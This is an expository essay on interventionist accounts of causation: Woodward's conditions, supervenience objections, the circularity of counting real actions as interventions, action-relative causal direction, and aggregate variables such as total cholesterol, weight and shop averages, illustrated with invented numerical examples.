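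Woodward replies that supposing a change and calculating what follows gives the wrong results in some cases. We can rearrange the equation that links the moon's pull to the tides and calculate a different pull from a different tide, but this does not show that the tides cause the moon's pull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* credits this point to Christopher Hitchcock. The equation can be solved in either direction, but interventions work in only one. Some interventions on the moon would change the tides, while damming a bay would not move the moon, apart from any minute effect on its orbit.

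A similar problem arises with the spins of two entangled particles. Most physicists deny that the relation between the spins is causal, and on the usual interpretation of quantum theory's no-signalling theorems, nobody can use one spin to control the other. But the spins obey a conservation law, so each carries information about the other, and calculation alone makes them look like cause and effect.

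The requirement also rules out changes that make no sense. We can define a variable with the values "lizard", "kitten" and "raven", but we have no idea what it would be to turn a particular raven into a kitten. (Some statisticians say much the same about race and sex, which is far more contentious.)

These replies give "possible" some content but no sharp boundary. The encyclopedia's notes concede that the direction from moon to tides is in a sense built into Woodward's four conditions, so it is unclear how much the word "possible" adds. Even people who accept interventions as a guide to causation disagree about some cases. Pearl holds that in a model of the whole universe "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene. Reutlinger sees no difficulty in supposing a different state of the universe and using the laws to calculate what state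 would follow. Woodward himself says that defenders of his notion of possibility should acknowledge the worries about its clarity.

Woodward's wording also leaves open what follows when no intervention on X is possible. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, distinguishes readings on which "X causes Y" is then true, false or undefined. It is true if the definition means "if someone intervened on X, Y would change", because an "if" statement is trivially true when its condition cannot be met. This reading absurdly implies that everything causes itself, because testing whether X causes X would require changing X by a route that leaves X alone, which is impossible. The claim is false if the definition requires an intervention to be possible. In 2008 Woodward called such claims "illegitimate or ill-defined". Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, lists a further option for cases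 such as the gravity of planet-sized bodies. The definition could require only that people can manipulate some events of the same type, so being able to move smaller masses would be enough even though we cannot move the moon.

### When lower-level variables fix X

Macro-variables raise a difficulty even on the most liberal reading of "possible". The temperature of a gas supervenes on the motions of its molecules, which means that the temperature cannot change unless some of those motions change. So not even a miraculous intervention could change the temperature while holding all the motions fixed.

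Baumgartner turns this into an objection to Woodward's definition. His main example is the mind. Suppose someone decides to phone a broker and reaches for the phone. The decision, M, supervenes on the state of the brain, P, and P causes the arm's movement, Y. Many philosophers hold that M is distinct from P, because different brain states could underlie the same decision. If M causes Y, there must be a possible ideal intervention on M with respect to Y, and it must be independent of every cause of Y that acts by a path that does not go through M. P is such a cause, because supervenience is not a causal relation and so P's path to Y does not go through M. But M cannot change unless P does, so anything that changes M is correlated with P. No ideal intervention on M with respect to Y is therefore possible, and by Woodward's definition M does not cause Y.

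The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had already reached the same conclusion by arguing that the brain state is sufficient for the movement, which leaves no causal role for the decision. His argument assumes that bodily movements do not routinely have two sufficient causes at once. Baumgartner's argument does not need this assumption, only that the brain state be a cause of the movement, whether or not it is sufficient.

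The argument applies far beyond minds. Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, gives the example of a gun, whose firing depends on the states of its particles. Each particle has some influence on the exact state of the victim's body, even if those in the handle act only through their tiny gravitational pull. By Baumgartner's reasoning, there is no ideal intervention on the gun's firing with respect to the victim's death, so the firing does not cause the death. Blanchard takes this to be a problem for Woodward's definition.

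Without modification, the definition excludes many ordinary interventions. Putting a container of gas in a water bath at 50°C would not be an ideal intervention on the gas's temperature with respect to whether the container bursts, because the molecules' motions also cause the bursting. It would not be an ideal intervention on any single molecule either, since each molecule's speed still depends on its collisions with the others.

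Woodward (2011) replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that such arguments rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed. Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* sets out the examples behind this reply. Researchers who test a drug do not try to vary its large-scale properties while holding its chemistry fixed. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, we accept that the redness of a scarlet card makes the pigeon peck, although nobody can remove the redness and leave the card scarlet.

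Baumgartner also reconstructs Woodward's amended conditions. A path from I to Y may now go through X or through a variable on which X supervenes. I must still be independent of Y's other causes, except those that act through X or such a variable. When we test whether X causes Y, we hold other variables fixed as before, but not the ones on which X or Y supervenes. The same exemptions apply to variables related by definition, such as a total and its parts. The water bath is then an ideal intervention on temperature again, provided it has no other side effects.

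Two simpler repairs do not work. Leaving the brain state out of the model does not help, because Woodward's conditions cover every cause of Y, whether or not the model includes it. Applying the conditions only to variables in the model would let too many interventions qualify. If the model left out atmospheric pressure, an experimenter who set the barometer's needle to match the pressure would count as intervening, and we would have to conclude that the barometer causes storms.

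The amended definition allows decisions to cause arm movements, but Baumgartner argues that it does so by stipulation. Suppose that on one theory the decision and the brain state both cause the movement, and on another the brain state alone does. The theories differ only about what would happen if someone changed the decision without changing the brain state, which is impossible. Every possible experiment would therefore have the same result on both, yet the amended definition always favors the first. Woodward answers that where no intervention could reveal a difference, there is no causal difference, so the two theories describe the same facts. Baumgartner points out that the arrow from the decision to the movement is then only a convention for drawing diagrams, and that a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible would leave it out.

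This objection is much weaker for the macro-variables that matter to an interventional quotient. Baumgartner accepts that a total is nothing over and above its parts, so the parts cannot distort a test of the total's effects. His doubts concern the view that the mind has causal powers that the brain lacks, and nobody needs to claim such powers for a total such as a vote count.

Blanchard's second objection does affect macro-variables. He argues that, under the amended conditions, wholes count as causing effects that only some of their parts cause. In the lamp example, suppose a buzzer sounds whenever the battery has charge, whatever the state of the wire, and let X be the number of working parts, counting the battery and the wire. Charging the battery raises X and sounds the buzzer. The effect on the buzzer runs through the battery, which the amended conditions allow because X supervenes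 partly on the battery. The number of working parts then counts as a cause of the buzzing, although the wire has nothing to do with it. Blanchard also examines two other repairs and finds that each either rules out the effects of wholes or attributes too many effects to them.

An interventional quotient avoids this mistake because it compares micro-states directly. If the outcome is the buzzer, and the list of interventions contains "leave alone", "charge the battery" and "repair the wire", there are two cells, one for each condition of the battery. The number of working parts does not matter. The choice between the original and amended conditions affects the quotient only by determining which interventions are on the list.

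### What each reading does to the states

Every feasible intervention is physically possible, and every physically possible one is coherent. A stricter reading of "possible" therefore allows fewer interventions. Adding interventions can split states but never merge them, so the stricter reading gives the same states or coarser ones.

A harbor town has a 5-meter sea wall in one state and a 20-meter wall in another. High tide is 2 meters, and the outcome is whether the next high tide floods the town. The list of interventions contains "leave alone" and every possible ideal intervention on the moon's distance. If "possible" means feasible, the list has no interventions on the moon, so the town stays dry in both states and they share a cell. They also share a cell if "possible" means physically possible, assuming that every lawful way of moving the moon also pulls on the sea and so isn't ideal.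 If "possible" means coherent, the list includes halving the moon's distance. If the tide grows in proportion to the tidal force, it then reaches 16 meters and floods the town only in the state with the 5-meter wall, so the two states are in different cells.

The coarser result is usually welcome, since harbor engineers, for example, don't need to plan for a moon at half its distance. But the quotient does not distinguish a missing intervention from one with equal effects. On the feasible reading, the two walls count as one state because no test separates them, which is weaker than knowing that they would respond alike. The quotient merges states when an intervention is impossible, whereas Woodward's 2008 view leaves the causal claim undefined.

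Counting every coherent intervention causes trouble if the states are meant to be shared by different world models. An intervention is coherent, in Woodward's sense, if some well-grounded theory is enough to work out its result, so the list of interventions depends on which theories one has. A navigator with good tide tables and no theory of gravity may predict tomorrow's high tide as well as a Newtonian, but cannot work out the tide for a moon at half its distance. The two sea walls are therefore one state for the navigator and two for the Newtonian. They would have the same list if they counted only feasible interventions and had the same equipment. If they counted the physically possible ones, the right list would be the same for both, since it depends only on the laws of nature, but neither could be sure what was on it.

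## Deciding which real actions carry out which interventions

Two people with the same equipment have the same list of feasible interventions only if they agree on which intervention each use of the equipment carries out. Fitting a new battery is an action in the world, while setting Battery to 1 is an intervention, which exists only in a model. If a rough technician fits a new battery and the lamp stays dark, one person may conclude that the model is wrong and another that the technician also broke the wire. They can't settle this from the equation Light = Battery × Wire, because it doesn't describe which interventions a technician's action carries out.

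### A prediction that cannot fail

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the gap with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which both average 0 and tend to rise and fall together. They have no hidden common cause, so either A causes B or B causes A. Sofia is sure that A causes B and tells Omar to test this by setting B to 5. If she is right, B will always be 5 and A will vary around 0 as before. If B causes A, Omar's data imply that the average of A will move to 2.5.

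Omar does something, and A then averages 2 while B still varies. Sofia tells him that he has not set B to 5. He tries something else, and now B is always 5 but A is always 1. Sofia tells him that he also intervened on A. On his third attempt, B is always 5 and A varies around 0, which she takes as confirmation that he has only set B to 5.

Sofia accepts an action as the intervention only when its results match her prediction. Suppose B did cause A and Omar changed only B. The average of A would move to 2.5, and Sofia could again tell him that he had also intervened on A.

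Her prediction has two readings. It could mean that whenever somebody does something that makes B always 5, A varies as before. Omar's second attempt refutes that. Or it could mean that whenever somebody makes B always 5 while A varies as before, B is always 5 and A varies as before. This is true whichever way the causation runs, so no experiment can test it.

Jørgensen and colleagues quote the philosopher Woodward on the "obvious worry about circularity" that arises if an intervention on X must, by definition, leave intact whatever mechanism connects X to Y. Woodward's four conditions avoid that requirement, and he replies that people can apply them without knowing whether X causes Y. If Omar understood how his equipment works, for example, he could know that his action has no side route to A without having any opinion about whether B causes A. Sofia has no such evidence. She infers the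 side route from the change in A, which might itself be evidence against her claim.

This is a good reply to Sofia, but it relies on other causal claims. On an interventionist account, the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure also depends on what would happen under an intervention on who takes the drug, and identifying that intervention requires further causal claims. Baumgartner and Drouet, whom Jørgensen and colleagues cite, argue that interventionist grounds alone can never justify calling something an intervention variable. In a drug trial this regress is harmless, because everyone agrees that a coin toss affects a patient's blood pressure only by determining who gets the drug. Such agreement is harder to reach about an economy.

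### Four reasonable requirements

Jørgensen and colleagues separate what happens in the world from what a model predicts. In the world, each action produces some probability distribution over the measured variables, and one of the actions is leaving the system alone. They do not assume that the world itself works like a causal model. The model only has to fit the data the system produces when nobody acts on it. An interpretation is a rule that connects the two by assigning to each action the interventions, possibly none, that the action carries out.

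A model is valid under such a rule if, for every action a and every listed intervention d,

if the rule counts a as d, then Pₐ(Z) = P(Z | do(d)).

Here Z stands for all the variables in the model. The left side of the equation is the distribution of Z after somebody does a, and the right side is the model's prediction for d.

One obvious rule, which Sofia uses, applies the mathematical definition of an intervention to real actions. A real action a counts as the intervention d if the variables that d changes now behave as d prescribes, all other variables still depend on their direct causes as before, and no new dependencies have appeared. These conditions hold exactly when the results of a equal the prediction for d. Under this rule, every model that fits the passive data is valid, and no experiment can refute one. Jørgensen and colleagues call the rule circular.

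They then ask what a better rule should look like. At the least, an action that counts as setting B to 5 must leave B at 5, and every rule they consider meets this condition. They add four requirements, to which we can give short names:

- Matching: if the results of an action equal the model's prediction for an intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
- Uniqueness: an action does not count as two interventions with different predictions.
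- Independence: whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on what else is on the list of interventions.
- No new links: an action that creates a dependence that the model's arrows do not allow counts as no intervention at all.

Any rule that meets all four conditions is the circular rule, at least for actions that change the distribution of the measured variables. This is true even though each condition sounds harmless. Suppose that a rule counts action a as intervention d. Because of the ban on new links, the results of a are compatible with the model's arrows. The model therefore predicts exactly these results for some intervention b, since b may replace the model's rule for every variable if necessary. If we add b to the list, a counts as b by matching and still counts as d by independence. By uniqueness, the model must then make the same prediction for b and d, so its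 prediction for d equals the results of a. The prediction is therefore correct whenever the rule counts an action as an intervention.

Omar's second attempt illustrates the proof. Its results are exactly what Sofia's model predicts for setting A to 1 and B to 5 together, so by matching it counts as that joint intervention. By uniqueness, it then can't also count as setting B to 5 alone, which is the only interpretation that would make its results contradict her model.

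### What each way out costs

A rule that allows experiments to refute models has to break at least one of the requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues construct five such rules.

| Rule | Requirement it breaks | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Count only interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes | Matching | Actions that cut off one variable and merely disturb another can refute a good model |
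| Count an action that changes several variables as a change to each one alone | Uniqueness | Any action on several variables at once can refute a good model |
| Of the actions that the previous rule accepts for an intervention, count only the simplest | Matching and uniqueness | Someone must supply a measure of simplicity |
| Accept actions that create new links | No new links | Nobody can refute a model with an arrow between every pair of variables |
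| Let the reading of an action depend on what else is on the list | Independence | Its inventors expect no use for it beyond showing that it is possible |

The first two drawbacks are serious. After Omar's first attempt, A averages 2 and B still depends on A. Under the rule that counts only cut-off variables, this is an intervention on A alone, because A has no causes in Sofia's model and B still depends on its cause. Her model then predicts that B will also average 2, but B averages 0, so the rule rejects the model. The rule that takes each variable alone counts his second attempt as setting B to 5 and also rejects the model. Yet Jørgensen and colleagues assume in their story that A does cause B, as Sofia believes. Both rules therefore reject a correct model because Omar was clumsy. Real actions usually affect several things, and it is hard to be sure that none of the available actions will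 cause this problem.

Restricting the test to the simplest actions is closer to what experimenters do. Suppose researchers pay volunteers to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and the volunteers take up hard exercise to compensate. Most people would say the study no longer shows what smoking does to the heart, because smoking the pack without the added exercise would be simpler.

But simplicity can be measured in more than one way. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a person who goes to one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, two positions pay +1 and one pays −1. On the right, one pays +1 and two pay −1. A model with only two variables, side and reward, predicts that going left pays +1 two times in three. If the simplest way of going left is the least specific one, the person picks a left position at random and the model is right. But if it is the one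 with the fewest steps, the person always goes to the nearest left position, which pays −1, and the model is wrong.

The measure must also come from outside the model. Galles and Pearl proposed measuring the distance between two situations by the number of interventions in the causal model needed to get from one to the other. Jørgensen and colleagues object that this amounts to using the circular rule again.

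The intervention set behind an interventional quotient therefore cannot come from the causal model alone. The model determines which changes it can represent, but not which real actions produce them. Take two working lamps, one with a sound wire and one with a frayed wire, in a shop whose only technician handles lamps roughly. The list of interventions contains "leave alone" and "charge the battery". With the same equations and the same technician, the lamps fall in different cells if his work counts as charging the battery, because they respond to it differently. They share a cell if his work counts only as a joint change to battery and wire, because that change is not on the list.

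A more detailed model does not settle which actions carry out an intervention. In work on causal abstraction, such as Beckers and Halpern's, a coarse intervention corresponds to certain interventions in a detailed model. The same question then arises for those interventions, and again for any still more detailed model, which Jørgensen and colleagues see as an infinite regress. They make an exception for artificial neural networks. In these, the wiring is itself a causal model, and there seems to be no doubt about what it means to set a neuron's activation. Elsewhere, they think, scientists rely on protocols and conventions that implicitly limit what counts as intervening on B only. They see less reason to expect such an understanding between a scientist and a language model that proposes experiments for the scientist to carry out.

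### Reading causes off elementary actions

Another approach is to choose the actions first and let them determine the arrows. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, start from a box with several displays and an equal number of knobs. If the box contains an electrical circuit, someone who knows the wiring may be able to tell that the third knob acts directly on only the third voltage. But tracing a wire from a knob to a voltage is the same sort of causal inquiry as tracing wires between the voltages. For a quantity such as gross national product, there may be no comparable mechanism to trace. Many policies affect it, and it is unclear which of them would be interventions on it.

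They therefore begin with a set of elementary actions. On their definition, X causes Y if the set contains only two types of action: those that change X and preserve the relation between X and Y, and those that leave X alone and change the relation. In one of their examples, a child puts a ball on a sloping track, and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes the starting positions but not how speed depends on position. Moving the light barriers changes how speed depends on position but not the positions, so position causes speed. Changing the speeds while keeping the same relation from speed back to position would take both changing the child and moving the barriers, with the two changes carefully adjusted to each other.

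Their urn example has no such mechanism to guide intuition. An urn contains blue and red balls, and a player has four elementary actions. The table shows what each action does to an urn with ten balls of each color.

| Action | Blue balls | Red balls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a red ball with a blue one | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Replace a blue ball with a red one | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Add a red ball | 10 | 11 | 21 |
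| Remove a red ball | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The two replacements change the number of blue balls and preserve the relation red = 20 − blue. Adding or removing a red ball changes the relation but not the number of blue balls. Under the definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red balls. The number of red balls does not cause the number of blue balls, because every action changes the number of red balls and no single relation between the two holds after all of them. With 11 red balls, for example, there are 9 blue balls after a replacement and 10 after an addition.

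The two replacements treat the colors symmetrically, but the definition makes them interventions on blue only because the player's other two actions are adding and removing red balls. If the player can add and remove blue balls instead, the same reasoning shows that red causes blue, and replacing a ball is an intervention on red. If the player can only replace balls, both directions fit. If the player can add, remove and replace balls of either color, no direction fits, and replacing a ball is not an intervention on either number, even though the physical act is the same in all four games.

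Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that this dependence "may be worrisome". They also describe an urn with many colors, in which the player can turn each color into the next one in a series and add or remove balls of the first color. If the player can instead add or remove balls of the last color, every arrow between the colors reverses. They defend the arrows by showing that they are compatible with ordinary causal models. If independent coin tosses determine which actions happen, a well-known algorithm for finding causal direction in data also gives the result that blue causes red. If other variables, with more tangible causes, influence which actions happen, the combined model still obeys the usual rules of probability for causal models.

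Their rabbit hutch example is less artificial. The variables are the total amount of food the rabbits eat in a day and the amount per rabbit. The elementary actions are changing the number of rabbits, changing the supply of food and giving the rabbits an appetizer. When there is plenty of food, extra rabbits raise the total but not the amount per rabbit, and the appetizer raises both, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, extra rabbits lower the amount per rabbit but not the total, and more food raises both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

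### Causes relative to a set of decisions

The idea that causes depend on the available actions is older. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter objected that Pearl left the notion of an intervention on a single variable undefined. Suppose we want to know whether thinking they are wealthy makes a person happy, and we can give someone a large sum of money that they know is stolen. Whether this is an intervention on wealth alone depends on whether the person minds that the money is stolen, so to classify the action we must already know whether it affects happiness directly.

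They replace the basic notion with three from decision theory: acts, consequences and states of the world. A state of the world determines what would happen under each act the decision maker could choose. In their main example, a doctor recommends a treatment or advises against it, the patient takes it or does not, and the patient recovers or does not. Each recommendation has four possible results, so there are 16 possible states, each describing how a patient would respond to each recommendation. The doctor rules out the four states in which the recommendation changes whether the patient recovers without changing whether the patient takes the treatment.

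In the remaining 12 states, if the patient does the same thing after either recommendation, the patient's recovery is also the same. Heckerman and Shachter say that recovery is unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by taking the treatment. In general, X is unresponsive to the decisions D in states limited by Y if, for every possible state S and any two acts d₁ and d₂,

Y(S, d₁) = Y(S, d₂) implies X(S, d₁) = X(S, d₂).

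A set of variables causes X with respect to D if X is unresponsive to D in states limited by that set and no proper subset has this property. Taking the treatment therefore causes recovery with respect to the recommendation.

A decision is a direct intervention on a variable if the variable responds to the decision and everything else is unresponsive to the decision in states limited by that variable. The recommendation is a direct intervention on whether the patient takes the treatment, and so is a small payment for taking it. A large payment may not be, since the patient could spend it on better health care.

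On this account, causal claims are always relative to a set of decisions. Sex may cause breast cancer with respect to changing an embryo's chromosomes at conception but not with respect to surgery at birth. In a gas cylinder with a movable top, pressure is a cause of volume if the decision is how much weight to put on the top, and volume is a cause of pressure if the decision is the height at which to fix the top. A variable that responds to none of the decisions is not a cause of anything with respect to them. A patient's genes are therefore not a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation, but they can be a cause of something if the decisions include gene therapy. Heckerman and Shachter do not require that anyone be able to carry out the decisions, so the dispute about which interventions are possible becomes a dispute about which decisions to imagine.

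### Whether the circle is gone

Starting from actions breaks Sofia's version of the circle. If she and Omar agree on a set of elementary actions before they see the results, she cannot disqualify an action afterwards because it moved A. The results may then fit one direction, both or neither, as with the urn, so they can count against her claim. The same is true of Heckerman and Shachter's definitions if the decision maker's beliefs are fixed in advance.

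Those beliefs already have causal content. To rule out the four impossible states, the doctor must believe that the recommendation affects recovery only through the treatment, which is the same condition as Woodward's ban on side routes. The doctor also cannot observe the state of the world, because nobody sees how the same patient would have fared on the other recommendation. Heckerman and Shachter assume that people can easily answer questions about such unseen outcomes, and report that in their experience decision makers are comfortable doing so. The assumption is plausible for doctors and patients, but much less so for governments and national products.

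Janzing and Garrido Mejia need no such beliefs in the urn example, but they do need to distinguish elementary actions from others. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their definition resembles the rule that counts each variable alone, which can fail because of a single joint action. Calling only some actions elementary excludes the joint ones. Janzing and Garrido Mejia suggest that simplicity can guide the choice, and point to quantum computing, where researchers treat an operation as elementary because a known physical interaction carries it out. But they say that the reason some actions are more elementary than others has to come from outside their framework.

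In the urn example, the causal conclusion depends on that reason. Adding a red ball and then replacing a red ball with a blue one has the same result as adding a blue ball. So if one player can replace balls and add or remove red ones, and another can replace balls and add or remove blue ones, each can reproduce any of the other's moves in at most two steps. Yet one concludes that blue causes red and the other that red causes blue. The interventional quotient depends less on which moves are called elementary. If the list of interventions contains every sequence of moves, both players have the same list and so the same states. If each player gets only one move, the lists differ and the states may differ too.

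## Quantities that can be changed in several ways: cholesterol, obesity and averages

Each move in the urn game changes the number of balls in one definite way, but a doctor can raise or lower a patient's total cholesterol in several ways. The total is roughly the sum of the cholesterol in two kinds of particle in the blood, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), so a change in either part changes the total.

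### Three diets with the same total

Researchers once thought that total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and they tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found the opposite. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues take this example from the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines and attribute the conflicting results to the two parts of total cholesterol, LDL and HDL. According to the scientific consensus they cite, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on heart disease.

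Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a patient's risk of heart disease over ten years, in per cent, is

risk = 10 + 0.1 × (LDL − 130) − 0.2 × (HDL − 50),

with both kinds of cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre of blood.

| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual diet | 130 | 50 | 180 | 10% |
| Raises LDL only | 160 | 50 | 210 | 13% |
| Raises HDL only | 130 | 80 | 210 | 4% |
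| Raises both | 150 | 60 | 210 | 10% |

A rise of 30 in the total has no single effect on the risk, which can rise by 3 points, fall by 6 or stay the same.

Woodward's conditions don't help here. If the diets affect the heart only through cholesterol, all three are ideal interventions on total cholesterol under his amended conditions, but they still have different results.

In this example, the micro-states are pairs of LDL and HDL levels. Setting a patient's cholesterol to either of two pairs has the same effect exactly when LDL − 2 × HDL is the same for both, so the partition by effects groups pairs by that quantity. It is 30 for the usual diet and for the diet that raises both levels, 60 for the diet that raises only LDL, and −30 for the diet that raises only HDL. Grouping by total cholesterol merges the last two, whose effects differ, and separates the first two, whose effects are the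 same. It is therefore neither finer nor coarser than the partition by effects.

### Weight lost by diet, exercise or surgery

In 2008, the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman raised a similar problem about whether obesity shortens life. People can lose weight by eating less, exercising or having surgery, and there is no reason to expect these to have the same effect on how long they live. Hernán and Taubman concluded that the question is too vague to answer until somebody specifies the intervention.

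Their argument relies on what statisticians call the consistency condition. Let Y(x) be the outcome a person would have if their exposure were x, for example their lifespan if they had a normal weight. Under this condition, if a person's actual exposure is x, the outcome we observe is Y(x). This connects data to questions about interventions. Without it, we could not use the lifespans of people with normal weight to infer how long an obese person would live at that weight. For a tablet that always contains the same dose, the condition is hard to doubt. But if a person would live longer after reaching a normal weight by running than by surgery, "the lifespan this person would have at normal weight" does not refer to a single number.

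Suppose that reaching a normal weight lengthens life by four years if people do it by exercise, two by diet and one by surgery, but shortens it by three if they do it by taking up smoking, which suppresses appetite. The table shows the methods people used in two towns whose inhabitants are otherwise alike.

| Method | Years gained | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 4 | 50% | 10% |
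| Diet | 2 | 30% | 30% |
| Surgery | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Smoking | −3 | 10% | 50% |
| Average gain | | 2.4 years | −0.4 years |

A researcher in Town A would find that losing weight lengthens life, and one in Town B would find that it shortens life. Neither would have made a statistical mistake, but a doctor could not use either average to predict the effect of a particular exercise program.

This emphasis on specific interventions is typical of the potential-outcome tradition in statistics, where the notation Y(x) comes from. The economist Guido Imbens, who works in that tradition, thinks economists like it partly because it requires causes to be things people can manipulate, which suits their interest in policy (Imbens (2020), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*).

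Pearl replied that do(obesity) has a meaning whether or not anyone can say how to carry it out. In his framework, replacing the equation for obesity is enough to define the intervention, as it was for the flame of the gas grill. If exercise also strengthens the heart, the model needs a direct arrow from exercise to lifespan in addition to the path through weight. The effect of obesity is then the effect of changing weight while leaving exercise alone. On this view, consistency is a theorem about causal models, not an assumption that researchers must defend.

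Pearl also argued that the effect is useful to people who can't set anyone's weight directly. Suppose that each point of body mass index above normal shortens life by 0.4 years and that a soda tax lowers the average index by half a point. If both relationships are linear and soda affects lifespan only through weight, the tax adds 0.2 years of life on average.

I think each side establishes less than it claims, though the two claims are compatible. Hernán and Taubman show that an estimated effect of obesity does not predict the results of a program unless the program's methods resemble those behind the data. This limits the estimate's use but does not make "obesity shortens life" meaningless. Pearl shows that a model containing obesity assigns an effect to it, but not that the model is right. Imbens makes a similar complaint about *The Book of Why*, by Pearl and Mackenzie, which lists the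 health-care cost of obesity among its opening questions. In his summary, the book's method works for such a question only if someone first supplies the full causal graph.

Pearl's reply also covers only one of the reasons why methods of losing weight differ in their effects. Exercise strengthens the heart as well as reducing weight, and a separate arrow into lifespan can represent that. But weight, like cholesterol, has parts. A person can lose ten kilograms as fat from around the organs, as fat from under the skin or as muscle. If these losses affect health differently, then "set this person's weight to 70 kilograms" doesn't determine the result, even when nothing but weight changes. Another arrow into lifespan can't fix this, because the weight variable itself combines the different parts.

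A more specific variable than weight may have the same problem. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24. An extra hour of exercise takes an hour from something else, and its effect on health may depend on whether the person gives up work or sleep. They also point out that a low speed limit and better public transport can both reduce traffic on a road. The speed limit may push drivers onto other roads, while better public transport would not.

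### Averages whose causal direction can reverse

In these examples the direction of causation was clear, and only the size or sign of the effect was in doubt. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give an example in which the direction of causation between two averages depends on which of their components someone changes. We can interpret its four variables as the weekly advertising (X₁, X₂) and sales (Y₁, Y₂) of two shops in a chain, in thousands of dollars. In the first shop, advertising determines sales, so Y₁ = X₁. In the second, the manager sets the advertising budget to match sales, so X₂ = Y₂. Head office looks only at average advertising and average sales.

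Suppose all four variables start at 10 and someone raises one of them to 14.

| Variable raised to 14 | What follows | Average advertising | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising in the first shop | its sales rise to 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Sales in the first shop | nothing | 10 | 12 |
| Advertising in the second shop | nothing | 12 | 10 |
| Sales in the second shop | its advertising rises to 14 | 12 | 12 |

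Someone who can intervene only on the first shop finds that raising average advertising raises average sales, but raising average sales doesn't change average advertising, and so concludes that advertising causes sales. Someone who can intervene only on the second shop concludes the opposite from equally good experiments. If interventions on both shops are possible, neither causal direction fits all four rows.

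Unlike the urn example, this one has ordinary, undisputed causal arrows between the detailed variables. The ambiguity appears only when head office takes the averages. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that even the direction of causation between such averages is "not a property of the system alone".

### Confounding that depends on how people change a total

Two variables are confounded when observing one has different implications for the other than setting it does, usually because they share a common cause, as the lamps' stickers and light do. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2023) show in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* that when a variable is a total, confounding can appear or disappear depending on how people change it.

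A hypothetical stationery shop sells pencils for $1 and pens for $5. Half of its days are quiet and half are busy. Revenue depends only on what the shop sells, so sales and revenue have no hidden common cause.

| Situation | Pencils | Pens | Total items | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 80 | 20 | 100 | $180 |
| Busy day | 100 | 100 | 200 | $600 |
| Staff reach 200 by selling more pencils | 180 | 20 | 200 | $280 |
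| Staff reach 200 with the busy-day mix | 100 | 100 | 200 | $600 |

In the records, revenue is $600 whenever the shop sells 200 items. If the manager orders the staff to sell 200 items and they do it by promoting pencils, revenue is only $280. Someone who knows only the totals would see that setting the total gives a different revenue from observing it, and would wrongly suspect a hidden common cause.

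The reverse can also happen. Suppose the busy days are those before a holiday, when gift-wrapping brings in an extra $80 whatever the shop sells. The holiday is now a true common cause of sales and revenue, and recorded revenue is $180 for 100 items and $680 for 200. The manager then runs an experiment on randomly chosen days. If the staff reach 100 items with 90 pencils and 10 pens, average revenue is $140 plus $40 from gift-wrapping, or $180. If they reach 200 with 90 pencils and 110 pens, it is $640 plus $40, or $680. These averages match the records, so comparing averages reveals no confounding, although the holiday still affects both sales and revenue.

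Zhu and colleagues therefore attach to each intervention on a total a probability distribution over the detailed states that produce it. For example, "Set total sales to 200" must also specify how likely each mix of pencils and pens is. They recommend the natural macro-intervention, in which the mix has the same distribution as in undisturbed records with that total, as in the last row of the table. If the detailed variables are not confounded, natural macro-interventions keep the totals free of confounding too, and a practitioner can use them without knowing the detailed causal model.

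A natural macro-intervention copies the mix of items but not the holiday. In the shop with gift-wrapping, it gives average revenue of $220 for 100 items and $640 for 200, a difference of $420. The records show a difference of $500, and the other $80 comes from the holiday. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), which examines the effects of aggregate treatments, warns against equating setting a total with selecting the cases that have that total. Doing so would make the number of items sold seem to raise gift-wrapping income by $80, although it has no effect on that income.

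The same paper notes that it may be impossible to select cases for values that never occur, and that these are often the values for which researchers want causal estimates. Natural macro-interventions have the same problem. If the shop has never sold 300 items in a day, its records contain no mix for the staff to copy.

### When a coarse model agrees with a detailed one

Rubenstein and colleagues give a general test of whether a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one. The test uses two maps. The first, τ, translates each detailed state into a coarse one, for example by adding LDL and HDL. The second, ω, translates each intervention that the detailed model allows into an intervention in the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

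P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Z | do(ω(i))).

X stands for the detailed variables and Z for the coarse ones. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result (left side) must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and using only the coarse model (right side).

Total cholesterol fails this test if the list contains both the diet that raises only LDL and the diet that raises only HDL. Each diet sets the total to 210, so ω would naturally translate both into "set the total to 210". The coarse model makes one prediction for that intervention, but the detailed model gives a risk of 13 per cent for one diet and 4 per cent for the other.

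The definition also requires every coarse intervention to have at least one detailed counterpart, and ω to preserve the order of interventions. One intervention precedes another if setting more variables, without undoing anything, turns the first into the second. For example, removing one light bulb from a room precedes removing that bulb and another.

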